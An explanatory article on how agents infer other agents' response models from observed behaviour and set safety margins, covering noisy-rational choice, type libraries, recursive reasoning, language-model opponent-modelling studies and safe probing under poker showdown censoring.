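# Learning other agents' response models from behaviour to set safety margins

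## What a response model is and how it sets a safety margin

A response model is a rule that gives the probability of each action another agent might take, given the situation and what the agent using the model does. The agent that infers the model is the modeller, and the agent whose actions it predicts is the modelled party. Drivers use rough response models when they judge whether an oncoming car will slow down for them. Engineers write explicit ones for robots, poker programs and automated negotiators. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace the practice back to early game theory and to a 1951 procedure called fictitious play, in which each player assumes that the other will keep choosing moves with the same frequencies as in the past.

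A modeller can fit a response model directly to another agent's past actions (opponent modelling), or it can infer the agent's goals (inverse reinforcement learning) and predict the actions that would serve them. Either way, the model will sometimes be wrong. A safety margin is the allowance the modeller makes for these errors, such as extra distance, a payoff it doesn't pursue, or a readiness to wait.

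### Best responses and guarantees

An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff against what the other side does. In a Stackelberg game, one side, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the follower sees it and responds. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) assigns these roles to two vehicles. For each manoeuvre open to the leader, the controller works out the follower's best response, then picks the manoeuvre that is best for the leader given that response. If several responses are equally good for the follower, the controller assumes the follower will choose the one that is best for the leader. This convention is standard but optimistic where a collision is possible.

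The calculation assumes that the follower's costs are known and that the follower minimises them. Without these assumptions, the modeller can still calculate a strategy's worst-case value, which is the payoff it guarantees whatever the other side does. The maximin value is the highest worst-case value among the available strategies.

*Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017) compares the payoff from trusting a prediction with the payoff a player can guarantee, using a five-move variant of rock-paper-scissors in which the players' interests partly overlap. A modeller that predicts "rock" and plays the best response earns 1.5 if the prediction is right. Choosing all five moves with equal probability guarantees 0, the maximin value. If the prediction is wrong, an opponent who maximises its own payoff leaves the modeller with −0.5, while one trying to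 harm the modeller can reduce its payoff to −1.5. Guarding against the worst case therefore means preparing for an opponent more harmful than a selfish one, except in games where one side's gain is always the other's loss.

### Noisy-rational choice

People seldom play exact best responses, so many response models make better actions likelier without making them certain. The usual formula is

P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(a′)),

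where Q(a) is the payoff the modelled party can expect from action a, counting what follows from it, and the sum runs over all the available actions. In short, P(a) is proportional to exp(β × Q(a)). The names noisy-rational, Boltzmann and quantal response all refer to this kind of choice. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still calls it the standard model of human decision-making.

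β sets how strongly payoffs affect the choice of action. At β = 0, every action is equally likely. As β goes to infinity, all the probability moves onto the best action, and the formula becomes the exact best response. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, apply the formula to a person walking across a room towards a known goal. They set Q for each step to minus the sum of the step's length and the straight-line distance then left to the goal. A step that adds a metre of detour is about 37% as likely as a step straight towards the goal when β is 1, and less than 1% as likely when β is 5.

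Fisac and colleagues prefer to read β as a measure of how well the model fits, rather than how rational the person is. Someone who walks around a coffee spill that the robot has no record of will look erratic under the formula, though nothing is wrong with their judgement. Researchers disagree about how well one number can capture such mismatches. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that a noisy-rational model with a fitted β approximates many known systematic biases well enough to improve inferences about what people want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that noise cannot account for all the ways in which people fall short of optimal action. The objection matters somewhat for safety margins, because lowering β spreads the predicted probability more widely, which generally makes the modeller more careful, but does not move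 the probability to where the person is heading.

### The yielding car

Suppose a driver wants to turn across the path of an oncoming car. Going gains 1 if the other car yields and loses 100 if it does not, and waiting pays 0. If p is the chance that the other car does not yield, going pays on average

(1 − p) − 100p = 1 − 101p,

which is positive only if p is below 1/101, or just under 1%. Under the noisy-rational formula, p falls below 1/101 once β times the other driver's advantage from yielding exceeds the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6.

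The driver has watched thirty cars in this situation, and all of them yielded, but thirty observations are weak evidence about a one-in-a-hundred event. If cars at this junction refused one time in twenty, going would lose about 4 on average, yet the driver would still see thirty yields in a row about 21% of the time.

The 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value at which thirty straight yields would have had only a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − p)^30 = 0.05 gives p of about 9.5%, nearly ten times the 1/101 below which going is safe on these payoffs. The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n after n trials without a failure, or 10% here. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* describes this rule as very accurate for large n. To bring the bound below 1/101, the driver needs about 302 yields and no refusals. With one refusal, the driver needs 478 observations.

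The driver can justify going by gathering more evidence or by lowering the stakes, and a physical margin lowers the stakes. If the driver pulls out slowly enough that a refusal means a loss of 10 instead of 100, the threshold rises from 1/101 to 1/11 and 32 clean observations are enough. If pulling out slowly also halves the gain from going, the driver needs 62 observations.

The same arithmetic means that ruling out rare disasters takes a great deal of testing. RAND, an American research organisation, applied it to self-driving cars, with human drivers as the benchmark. There were 32,719 deaths on American roads in 2013, over nearly 3 trillion miles a year, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure to show a rate that low with 95% confidence, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article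 on the RAND analysis.

All of these figures hold only if the observations are independent and the response stays the same. If the thirty yields came from three drivers, ten from each, and each driver has a fixed habit, there are only three independent cases and the upper bound is about 63%. The response may also change, and no number of observed yields can show whether the next car faces the same situation as the last 302. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Strigini, 2025), a post to a system safety mailing list, describes the RAND argument as an inference from accident-free operation that assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used".

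### Three ways to act on an uncertain model

A modeller with limited data can trust its best estimate, guard against every model consistent with the data, or guard against every action the other agent could take.

Trusting the estimate gives the highest payoff when the estimate is right. When it is wrong, Damer and Gini point out, the result can be arbitrarily bad. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) shows that a slightly wrong model leads to only slightly worse results, but what counts as slight depends on the payoffs. For the turning driver, each percentage point of error in p shifts the expected payoff by about 1, which is as much as a successful turn is worth. The best estimate is also not always obvious. After thirty yields, the raw frequency puts p at zero, but a Bayesian who started by treating every value of p as equally likely would put its average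 at 1/32 and would still wait.

Guarding against every model the data allow means keeping a set of candidate models and choosing the strategy whose payoff is highest under the least favourable of them. Wang, Boularias and colleagues (2011), in *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*, build such a set around the observed frequencies. It contains every strategy within a distance

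ε = [(k − 1) ln(N + 1) − ln δ] / N

of those frequencies, where k is the number of actions open to the other side, N is the number of observations and δ is the accepted chance that the true strategy lies outside the set. (Distance here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) As N grows the set shrinks towards the truth, and the cautious strategy approaches the best response. The cost falls early on, in gains forgone while data are scarce, and it depends heavily on how tightly the modeller draws the set. With δ at 5%, thirty yields leave this set open to refusal rates of up to 19%, twice the exact bound, because the formula has to serve for any number of actions and any pattern of play.

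The modeller can guard against every possible action without any data by playing its maximin strategy. For the driver, that means waiting forever, since any chance of going exposes it to the loss of 100. In one of Wang and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors tests, the opponent plays rock 60% of the time and each of the other moves 20%. The maximin strategy earns nothing on average against this opponent, while always playing paper would earn 0.4 a round. In robotics, Fisac and colleagues describe the same difficulty as a trade-off between safety and "liveness", because a robot that plans around every movement a person could make may hardly be able to move. Their system accepts a 1% probability of collision, but they leave the choice of that figure to the designers or operators.

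For the driver, the choice comes down to how many clean observations it takes before going.

| What the driver relies on | Yields needed, with no refusals |
|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 1 |
| Bayesian average, all values of p equally likely at the start | 100 |
| Exact 95% upper bound | 302 |
| Set used by Wang and colleagues, δ = 5% | 995 |
| Protection against every possible action | Never goes |

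Waiting also causes losses if each observation uses up a turn the driver could have taken. If the other cars would in fact always have yielded, waiting for 302 observations means a loss of 302, about three times the loss from one failure to yield. The case for the stricter rows is strongest when the driver can watch other people's turns without giving up their own, or when later gains cannot make up for the loss from a failure to yield.

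### Two ways a response can change

The response may change as a side effect of the modeller's new behaviour. Suppose the driver collected its 302 yields while edging forward, ready to brake. Satisfied with the bound, it now pulls out briskly. Other cars may brake harder for a bold driver, or may have less time to brake, and the record covers neither case. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give a similar example, in which data on pedestrians crossing in front of a slow car are no longer valid evidence once the car accelerates. They call this an interaction-driven shift. The problem is circular, because the margin determines the plan, the plan alters the other agents' behaviour, and the modeller measured that behaviour to set the margin. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using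 Conformal Risk Control* (2026) computes its margin from data gathered in advance, and lists a shift in deployment among its main limitations. These shifts can happen even if the other agents don't know that a model exists. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study the general case, in which acting on a prediction changes the outcome it was meant to predict.

An agent may also change its response deliberately because it is being modelled. A commuter who meets the same cautious automated car every morning could work out that refusing to yield a few times will keep it giving way for months, and refuse for that reason. A more devious commuter could yield whenever little is at stake, to build a misleading record. Damer and Gini regard such errors, where the opponent exploits the modeller's response to a bad prediction, as the ones that matter in practice.

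The boundary between the two is not sharp, since Perdomo and colleagues' framework formally includes people who adapt strategically to a classifier. But the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that work on performative prediction tends to assume that behaviour shifts smoothly, while the other models in the survey begin from what the agents want. Smoothness is very useful for setting a safety margin. If a small change of plan can produce only a small change in response, the modeller can adjust its plan in small steps and enlarge the margin to cover each one. But a party that knows the driver will go after 302 yields has no reason to change gradually, and can yield 302 times and refuse the next time.

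## Predicting another agent's actions from its past play

A record of thirty yields is a small opponent model. (Albrecht and Stone explain that the term is used even when the other agent isn't an opponent because much of the early work dealt with competitive games such as chess.) A modeller can make more precise predictions from the same record by sorting it by situation, comparing it with types of driver seen before, or training a predictor on many drivers at once. These methods gain precision by assuming more about the other agent.

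### Counting actions by situation

The simplest method keeps a tally for every situation. If the other agent has faced situation s N(s) times, and chose action a on N(s, a) of those occasions, the model predicts

P(a | s) = (N(s, a) + α(a)) / (N(s) + Σ α(a′)).

Each α is the number of imaginary observations of one action, counted before any real ones, and the sum runs over all the actions. Statisticians call this a Dirichlet prior. With one imaginary yield, one imaginary refusal and thirty real yields, the estimated probability of refusal is 1/32, the same as the earlier Bayesian average, whereas the raw frequency is zero.

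The starting counts can also encode prior knowledge. Albrecht and Stone describe a poker program by Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011) whose opponent model starts from an equilibrium strategy, which is how a fully rational player would play, and then shifts towards the observed frequencies of the opponent's actions.

Choosing which situations to count separately is harder. If drivers yield more readily to a slow car than to a fast one, a single tally mixes two habits. But splitting the record leaves fewer observations for each situation. If drivers yielded all 30 times, the estimated chance of refusal is 1/32 for the whole record, but 1/12 in each of three speed bands with ten observations. Five yes-or-no features would make 32 situations, which is more than the number of observations. Some methods in Albrecht and Stone's survey search for the smallest set of conditions that predicts about as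 well as the largest. None of them can help if the other agent acts on something the modeller never sees, such as being late for work.

Counting also requires a list of the possible actions and a way to tell which one the agent took. In robot soccer, a player sees only that the ball has moved and must infer that somebody attempted a pass. In poker, a player who folds never shows the cards that led to the decision.

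### Updating over a library of types

A modeller that counts actions must start from scratch with every new agent. Type-based reasoning saves time by assuming that the new agent behaves like one of several known types, each of which is a complete response model. The modeller gives every type a prior probability. After each action, it multiplies each type's probability by the chance that the type would have taken that action, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

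Suppose the driver meets the same commuter every morning and allows for two types. A courteous commuter refuses to yield 0.5% of the time and an assertive one 30% of the time, and the driver starts out 80% confident that this one is courteous. The predicted chance of refusal is then

0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 6.4%.

After the commuter yields once, the weight on "courteous" becomes 0.8 × 0.995 = 0.796 and the weight on "assertive" becomes 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Dividing each by their total, 0.936, gives 85% and 15%, and the predicted chance of refusal drops to 4.9%. After eight yields in a row, "assertive" is down to 1.5% and the predicted chance of refusal is 0.94%, just under 1/101, so the driver goes. The exact 95% bound would have required 302 yields.

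Eight yields contain no more evidence than before, but the driver needs less evidence because the library rules out some commuters in advance, such as one who refuses 3% of the time. Against such a commuter, going loses about 2 on average. Yet after 100 mornings with 97 yields and 3 refusals, the update favours "courteous" over "assertive" by more than ten billion to one. The predicted chance of refusal settles at 0.5%, a sixth of the true figure, so the driver keeps going, and more data only makes the driver surer of the wrong type. Albrecht and Stone point out that these probabilities measure how likely the types are relative to each other, so they cannot show that the whole library is wrong.

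A hypothesis test can show that neither type fits the commuter's behaviour. If the commuter were courteous, three or more refusals in 100 mornings would happen only about 1.4% of the time, so a test at the usual 5% level rejects that type. The assertive type fits far worse, so the test rejects it too. The driver can then fall back on a maximin strategy, or limit how far it departs from one. However, the test does not identify the right model, and in this example it works only after the refusals have happened, each of which loses the driver 100 if the driver was going at the time.

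The library does not have to contain the exact type. Albrecht and Stone report that a program by Barrett and colleagues (2011) performed well in a pursuit game on a grid using types that were only similar to the real ones. How similar they have to be depends on the payoffs. The difference between refusal rates of 0.5% and 3% would not matter for most purposes, but it matters here because the two rates fall on opposite sides of the 1/101 threshold.

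Players built on large language models (LLMs) now use type libraries too. *SAGE* (2026) describes one that plays Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids, and assigns percentages to named opponent types such as Mirror, Conservative and Greedy. In one hand, the player assigned 85.5% to Conservative, a type that would have bid 1, but the opponent could only bid 3 or 4. The player rejected the hypothesis and bid 5. The error was easy to detect because the rules made the predicted bid impossible. It would be harder to detect that a commuter refuses slightly more often than predicted, because that breaks no rule.

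### Fitted parameters and learned predictors

The modeller can use one response rule with an adjustable parameter, such as β in the noisy-rational formula, instead of a list of types. With two actions, the odds of yielding under this formula are exp(β × advantage), where the advantage is what the other driver gains by yielding. Suppose the advantage is 1 and the modeller sees 27 yields and 3 refusals. The observed odds are 9 to 1, so the best-fitting β is ln 9, or about 2.2.

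Unlike a tally, the fitted rule can predict behaviour in situations the modeller has never observed. If yielding is worth half as much to the other driver, the odds of yielding fall to 3 to 1 and the chance of refusal rises to 25%. If it is worth twice as much, the odds are 81 to 1 and the chance of refusal is 1.2%. But the modeller has to know the other driver's payoffs, and every kind of lapse has to become rarer as the stakes grow. A driver who fails to yield because they did not see the car will not do so less often when more is at stake. β also needs a prior, just as the counts do, because after thirty yields out of thirty the best-fitting β is infinite and the rule predicts that refusals never happen.

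A neural network can learn the whole rule from past interactions, without anyone choosing the situations or writing down the payoffs. It takes the history as input and outputs a probability for each action. Some networks in Albrecht and Stone's survey also learn types. Lockett and colleagues (2007) trained one network to describe an opponent as a mixture of types, and another to choose actions given that mixture. Learned predictors usually need a lot of data, and most of the training happens before the interaction, so they are hard to correct during it. They also have a library problem, which is harder to notice because the training opponents serve as the library and nobody has written down which kinds of behaviour they cover.

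### Opponents that change during play

Suppose the commuter yields fifty times, then starts a new job with earlier hours and refuses every morning. The driver with the two-type library keeps going through four refusals before the predicted risk rises back above 1/101. After a hundred yields, it would take eight. A longer record of yielding makes this driver slower to react, because the driver assumes the commuter's type is fixed, so the refusals have to outweigh all the earlier yields.

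The usual remedy is to give older behaviour less weight. Billings and colleagues (2004), also in the survey, built a poker program that weights recent actions more heavily. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) similarly instructs a language model to pick the opponent's strategy from a fixed menu, favouring the most recent consistent behaviour if it detects a shift.

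A modeller that forgets old observations quickly enough to catch a change in the commuter cannot gather enough evidence to claim that the commuter refuses only one time in a hundred. If every observation loses 10% of its weight each round, the whole record never weighs more than ten fresh observations. With one imaginary yield and one imaginary refusal that keep their full weight, the refusal estimate can never fall below 1/12, so the driver waits forever.

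Other methods restrict how the agent can change, for instance by assuming that it occasionally switches between a few fixed behaviours or that its behaviour eventually stops changing. Albrecht and Stone list modelling agents whose behaviour changes among the field's open problems, since there is essentially no limit on what another agent may do in future.

### Opponents that model the modeller

Behaviour often changes because the other agent is learning too. Recursive models are meant to account for this by simulating the other agent's reasoning, including its reasoning about the modeller.

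In one game, everyone picks a number from 1 to 100, and the player closest to 80% of the average wins. Players who choose at random (level 0) average about 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks 40. A level-2 player expects a group of level-1 players and picks 32, a level-3 player picks about 26, and each higher level picks a lower number. In hide-and-seek with two hiding places, each extra level can reverse the prediction. A hider that usually goes left will go right if it expects the seeker to have noticed the habit, and left again if it expects the seeker to anticipate the switch.

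The modeller has to stop the recursion at some depth and assume something simple at the bottom, such as random choice. Albrecht and Stone point out that the method also assumes each player thinks it reasons more deeply than the other, which cannot be true of both, and expects the other to choose the best action given its beliefs. The computation grows quickly if the modeller considers several candidate models at every level.

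Camerer and colleagues (2004) fitted a model to a large body of human play and found that people reason to an average depth of about 1.5 levels. They assumed that depths follow a Poisson distribution, which would put about 22% of people at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and 19% deeper. A modeller that treated everyone as level 1 would therefore be wrong about two people in three. It would do better to treat the levels as a library of types and update the probability of each as it observes play, although, as with any library, the true type may be missing. Modelling very deep reasoning may add little. When de Weerd and colleagues (2013, 2017) had artificial players compete in rock-paper-scissors and negotiation, levels beyond 2 brought no significant benefit.

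In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can work out an opponent's level of reasoning. People and models played 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of three algorithms, programmed to reason at levels 0, 1 and 2. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to the opponent and did better than the 184 human players. In a second game, where an employee decides whether to work or shirk and an algorithm decides whether to inspect, GPT-5 scored about the same as people.

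### Forecasts against opponents with known probabilities

Scores like these show that a model adapts, but not how accurate its estimate of the opponent's behaviour is, because the true probabilities are unknown for most opponents. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, therefore used opponents whose probabilities they could read from a simulator.

The game is repeated hide-and-seek with two actions. The seeker gains 1 for matching the other player's action and loses 1 otherwise, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. In the main live tests, each pairing plays 20 matches of 50 rounds. Some opponents follow simple habits, such as repeating a move that has just won. Others are recursive learners. The lowest-order learners learn how often the other player picks each action, and the higher-order ones model players who are also learning. In every round, the simulator records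 the true probability of the opponent's next action. For recursive learners, it also records what the opponent expects the other player to do.

Xie and colleagues then scored forecasts on recorded histories, where a forecast cannot affect what happens next. They used the mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the true one. On one set of 60 matches, always forecasting 50% would have given an error of 0.0587. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model, initially had an error of 0.0812 on that set, worse than the constant forecast. After fine-tuning on the opponents' true action probabilities, its error fell to 0.0099.

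However, the fine-tuned model's prompt included the opponent's specification, meaning its type, parameter settings and starting state. On a fresh set of matches, the error was 0.0121 with the specification and 0.0518 without it. The square roots of these errors give a typical miss of 11 percentage points with the specification and 23 without it. The constant guess had a typical miss of about 24 points on the earlier set, so nearly all the benefit of the model's forecasts disappeared without the specification.

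Some of this came from the training, which had always supplied the specification. Xie and colleagues continued the training with the specification left out of half the examples. When tested without the specification, the error was then 0.0337, compared with 0.0493 after the same amount of further training with the specification always present. Forecasts got better for the two higher orders of recursive opponent but worse for the simplest.

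GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, also did better with supplied information than with its own inferences. Given the opponent's exact update rules, it computed the action probability to within 0.001 on 52 of 54 decisions. Without the rules, its reports of what the opponent expected had an error of 0.0272, compared with 0.0126 for a constant guess. Xie and colleagues then replaced GPT-5.4's estimate of the opponent's belief with the true one and changed nothing else.

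| Forecaster | What it had besides the history | Mean squared error | Typical miss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Opponent's specification | 0.0121 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Nothing | 0.0518 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, further training with mixed examples | Nothing | 0.0337 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own estimate of the opponent's belief | 0.0432 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | The opponent's true belief | 0.0148 | 12 |

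The Qwen and GPT rows come from different histories, so only comparisons within each model are fair. With the true belief, GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 52 of the 54 decisions, up from 36. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule for turning the belief into an action could explain this result. The 54 decisions also come from only six matches.

The histories contained enough information for more accurate predictions. In a larger test on 24 matches, a predictor that Xie and colleagues had trained on this kind of opponent had an error of 0.019, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4 given the same observations. The trained predictor had in effect learned the library beforehand, whereas GPT-5.4 had to infer the type of opponent from at most nine rounds of play, which is closer to modelling a stranger. GPT-5.4 is the newest model in these studies, and later models may have narrowed the gap.

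### Why a good payoff does not show a good model

In a two-action game, every forecast on the same side of 50% leads to the same move. Suppose the opponent goes left 55% of the time. A seeker that forecasts 55% and one that forecasts 95% will both go left, so we can't distinguish them by their scores. Both will earn 0.1 a round on average, though the second expects 0.9.

In two experiments, language models earned higher payoffs but still predicted their opponents poorly. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on good moves, and its payoff against a recursive opponent rose in both roles. On six short histories, the fine-tuned model's action forecasts still had an error of 0.131, compared with 0.052 for a constant guess. Sohail and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict its opponent's move before choosing its own in the inspection game. This raised its average payoff from 14.2 to 22.4,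 but its predictions were right less than half the time. Across the groups in that game, players who switched moves more often earned more, so the prompt may have helped by making Gemini less predictable.

The difference is serious for a safety margin because the threshold is far from 50%. The turning driver goes if the chance of refusal is below 1/101. Forecasts of 0.1% and 5% would be equally good in hide-and-seek, but here the driver would go at 0.1% and wait at 5%. A modeller's record in games with a threshold near 50% is therefore very little evidence of its accuracy near 0% or 100%. Its forecasts need to be scored directly, against known probabilities where possible and otherwise against a long run of outcomes. *RevengeBench* (2026) offers another kind of test by requiring a model to write its hypothesis about its opponent as a program that can run.

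### Adding structure and simulation

If language models are better at using information about an opponent than at inferring it, one remedy is to structure the inference for them. *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model build a diagram of how the opponent decides. The diagram starts with an arrow from each observable fact to the opponent's action. After each round, the model suggests what the opponent might have been thinking. The system adds these suggestions to the diagram as intermediate steps and keeps the ones that recur most often. To predict the next action, the model works through the diagram from the facts to the action, and at each step it consults stored examples of reasoning that led to correct predictions about the same opponent.

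Cao and colleagues tested the system on the 80%-of-the-average game, with GPT-4o on both sides. They added its parts one at a time:

| Version | Prediction deviation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 43.0% | 0.04 |
| With a fixed diagram | 30.4% | 0.19 |
| With intermediate steps | 27.1% | 0.51 |
| With pruning of rare steps | 26.9% | 0.54 |
| With stored examples (full system) | 25.3% | 0.61 |

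Accuracy and win rate improved together, but not in proportion. The fixed diagram brought the largest gain in accuracy but only a modest gain in wins, while the intermediate steps improved accuracy by only 3.3 points and more than doubled the win rate. Because the closest player wins each round, a small improvement in the right place can decide many rounds.

The finished opponent model also works when a different language model uses it. LLaMA-3-8B's prediction deviation fell from 76.1% to 45.8% when it loaded the diagram and examples that GPT-4o had built against the same opponent. Cao and colleagues caution that the diagram's arrows show dependencies inferred from observation, which may not be the real causes of the opponent's choices. The system also stores the reasoning behind every correct prediction, so it can store a wrong explanation that happens to give the right answer.

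*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies fictitious play to negotiation. People and language models almost never repeat a sentence exactly, so instead of counting past actions, the method has one language model read the past negotiations and play the opponent. The negotiating model drafts five candidate messages, simulates the rest of the conversation after each, and sends the one with the best simulated result.

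In the main game, a buyer with a budget of 63 repeatedly haggles with a seller whose cost is 43. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash that could see their earlier negotiations mostly failed to improve over 20 episodes. Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 all earned more with opponent simulation than without it, both in this game and in a second one about trading resources. The method had the highest average gain in 11 of 12 comparisons with other ways of using extra computation, though several of the leads were smaller than the reported uncertainty. Liu and colleagues also found that the message the opponent model ranked best increasingly matched the one that would have done best against the real opponent. This check did not measure how accurate the model's probabilities were.

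They also prove that the payoff lost by using a wrong opponent model grows at most linearly with the sum of the model's errors over the opponent's turns. The loss is therefore small if the errors are small at every point the conversation could reach, including points that no past negotiation has covered. But the proof assumes payoffs between 0 and 1, while the turning driver's payoffs run from −100 to 1, so the same error can lower the driver's payoff by about a hundred times as much.

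Two features of the method suit haggling better than driving. First, like ordinary fictitious play, it models the opponent's average behaviour, as if the opponent never changed. In simple games, fictitious play with some randomness added to each choice still does nearly as well against a changing opponent, on average over many rounds, as the best fixed strategy in hindsight. That average can include some bad rounds after the opponent changes, which a negotiator can usually tolerate. Second, the simulated opponent is prompted to assume the best outcome for the modeller when it is unsure how the real opponent would respond. This optimism encourages the negotiator to try offers it would otherwise avoid, and a failed deal gives a payoff of 0. A driver using the same rule would assume, when unsure, that the other car will yield.

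*EpiAgent* (2026) trains a language model to guess the other side's private information, such as the card it holds. The model's reward depends on how well its guess predicts what it observes next, so no one has to reveal the private information. This follows the logic of the two-type update, in which a hypothesis gains weight by making the observed actions likely. In bargaining and in Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker, the trained agent outperformed both prompted models and a model trained by reinforcement learning without the separate belief step. Its guesses about the private information also became more accurate during training. The agent estimates what the other side holds, but not what the other side believes about the agent.

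## What observation hides, and how to probe safely

The predictors described so far learn from a record of what the other agent did in each situation, but that record often lacks the information needed to predict the agent's response. A driver who always waits can watch hundreds of oncoming cars go past and learn nothing about whether they would have yielded, because none of their drivers had to choose. Similarly, a poker player who folds (gives up the hand) doesn't get to see the opponent's cards.

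### Two opponents with the same fold rate

Suppose an opponent facing a bet is equally likely to hold a strong hand or a weak one, and can either fold or call. Opponent A folds 10% of its strong hands and 60% of its weak ones. Opponent B folds 60% of its strong hands and 10% of its weak ones. Both fold 35% of the time. After a million bets, a modeller that only counts folds will have a very precise estimate of that rate, but it will still assign A and B the same probabilities it started with.

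The two opponents call for different replies. Say the pot and the bet are both 1, and the modeller's hand beats every weak hand and loses to every strong one. If it checks (declines to bet), both players show their cards and it wins the pot half the time, for an average of 0.5. If it bets, it wins 1 when the opponent folds, wins 2 when a weak hand calls and loses 1 when a strong hand calls:

- against A: 0.35 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 − 0.45 × 1 = 0.30
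- against B: 0.35 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 − 0.20 × 1 = 1.05

The modeller should therefore check against A and bet against B. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, calls opponents like A and B public twins because their visible actions have the same frequencies.

### Why a narrower interval can miss the truth

The modeller does see the opponent's cards when a hand reaches a showdown, where the remaining players reveal them. It could keep only those hands, sort them by the opponent's cards, and count what the opponent did with each. Guo proves that this estimate converges to

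P(a | I, R) = [P(R | I, a) / P(R | I)] × P(a | I),

where a is an action, I is the opponent's situation including its cards, and R is the event that the cards come out. The fraction compares how often action a leads to a showdown with how often the situation does overall. A fold never leads to one, so the estimated fold rate is zero for strong and weak hands alike, whichever opponent the modeller faces.

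A fold rate of zero is obviously wrong, but the same bias is harder to notice in other actions. Suppose an opponent with a strong hand calls 60% of the time, raises 30% and folds 10%. Its calls always lead to a showdown, but its raises do so only half the time because the modeller often folds in reply. Overall, 75% of these hands reach a showdown, so the raise rate estimated from showdowns alone is (0.5 / 0.75) × 30%, or 20%.

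After 50 such showdowns, a 95% confidence interval around 20% runs from about 9% to 31%, which still includes the true rate of 30%. After 1,000, the interval narrows to between 17.5% and 22.5% and excludes the true rate. The interval accounts for the size of the sample but not for how the hands were selected. In Guo's simulated poker endgames, all the intervals built this way contained the true values at up to 10,000 hands, but only 69–74% did at a million hands.

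### Recovering hidden folds by subtraction

The modeller can avoid this bias by dividing by all the hands instead of only the ones that reached a showdown. Since the opponent must do something with every strong hand,

share of hands strong and folded = share strong − share strong and not folded.

In 10,000 bets, the opponent will hold about 5,000 strong hands and 5,000 weak ones. Against A, the modeller sees about 4,500 strong hands and 2,000 weak hands call. The missing 500 strong hands and 3,000 weak hands are folds, so the fold rates are 10% and 60%. Against B, the two call counts are reversed.

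The subtraction works only if the modeller knows how often the deal produces each hand, and if every call leads to a showdown. If someone folds after the call, the call is missing from the showdown record and the modeller mistakes it for a fold. The modeller also has to bet to learn the response, so it may need to use probes, which means making bets it would normally avoid and staying in hands it would normally give up.

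According to *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints* (Davis, Waugh and Bowling, 2018), most earlier work on modelling poker opponents either assumed that folded cards become visible or ignored the opponent's actions and used only the payoffs. The paper's own probe chooses at random among all the actions except folding, which gathers unbiased data but can lose a lot. In one of Guo's endgames, an equilibrium strategy loses at most 0.043 antes a hand on average (an ante is the stake each player puts in at the start), while the random probe could lose 2.313.

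### Safe observation capacity

Guo instead sets a permitted loss, ρ, and allows only strategies whose worst-case value is at most ρ below what the equilibrium strategy guarantees. This limit holds for every probe and every later reply, even if the modeller's estimates are wrong or the opponent adapts. It applies to the average result, so a player can still lose more in a single hand.

The safe observation capacity of a situation is the highest rate at which any permitted strategy can bring it about, counting the modeller's choices and the deal but not the opponent's choices. A larger ρ permits more strategies, so the capacity never falls as ρ rises. Suppose the equilibrium strategy never bets in the situation of interest, and a strategy that always bets there and plays on to a showdown has a worst-case value 2 antes lower. With ρ at 0.1, the modeller can use this probing strategy in a random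 5% of hands, and with ρ at 0.2, in 10%. Further increases in ρ eventually add less capacity, because the modeller first uses the ways of reaching the situation that give up the least worst-case value.

The capacity also determines how long learning takes. Leaving out a factor that depends on the required confidence, the number of hands is about

N = 1 / (κ × π × ε²),

where κ is the capacity, π is the chance that the opponent reaches the situation and doesn't fold, and ε is the acceptable error. If the modeller probes in 5% of hands and half of those give the opponent a strong hand, κ is 2.5%. Opponent A calls with 90% of its strong hands, so estimating its response to within 5 percentage points takes about 18,000 hands. For weak hands, which A calls with only 40% of the time, it takes 40,000. Halving the permitted loss doubles both figures, and halving the acceptable error quadruples them.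 Guo proves that, under certain conditions, no other method with the same guarantee could need far fewer.

Guo checked the formula on 12 situations in which the betting could continue after the opponent's response. Raising the permitted loss, ρ, from 0.1 to 0.5 antes roughly halved the number of hands typically needed for 5-point accuracy, from about 550,000 to 260,000. In simulations of a million hands, the rate at which cards were revealed was within 2.6% of the prediction in every case.

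### Results at one million hands

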